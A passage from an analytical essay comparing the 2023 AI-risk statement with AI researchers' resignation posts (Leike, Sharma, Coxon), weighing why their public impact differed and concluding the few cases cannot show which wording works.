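| How AI becomes dangerous | Not stated | Companies race to build self-improving AI | Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence |
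| Date | None | By the end of the decade | Within ten years |
| Stated confidence | "Risk" | "Could" | More than 10 percent |
| Requested response | Make it a global priority | Researchers should call for "different conditions" | None |

The 2023 statement was the vaguest of the three, yet a summit and a presidential order followed within six months. The statement also had far more famous signatories, and it reached governments that were already arranging meetings about AI, while Coxon's post reached a president who had called such warnings a hoax. The two cases differ in at least six ways, any of which could explain the results, so they don't show that vague warnings work better.

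For the same reason, the two cases can't show whether a warning must include a remedy to work. To find out, researchers would have to compare many warnings, including those that nobody noticed. The resignation posts by Leike, Sharma and Coxon are a small start on that comparison. All three made similar complaints about similar companies, but Coxon's post had about 170 times as many views as Sharma's. Timing, luck and Hubinger's support probably explain more of that gap than wording does.

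It is also too early to compare the results. By the end of November 2026, twelve weeks had passed since Coxon resigned. Twelve weeks after the 2023 statement, Biden had not yet signed his order and the Bletchley summit was more than two months away.
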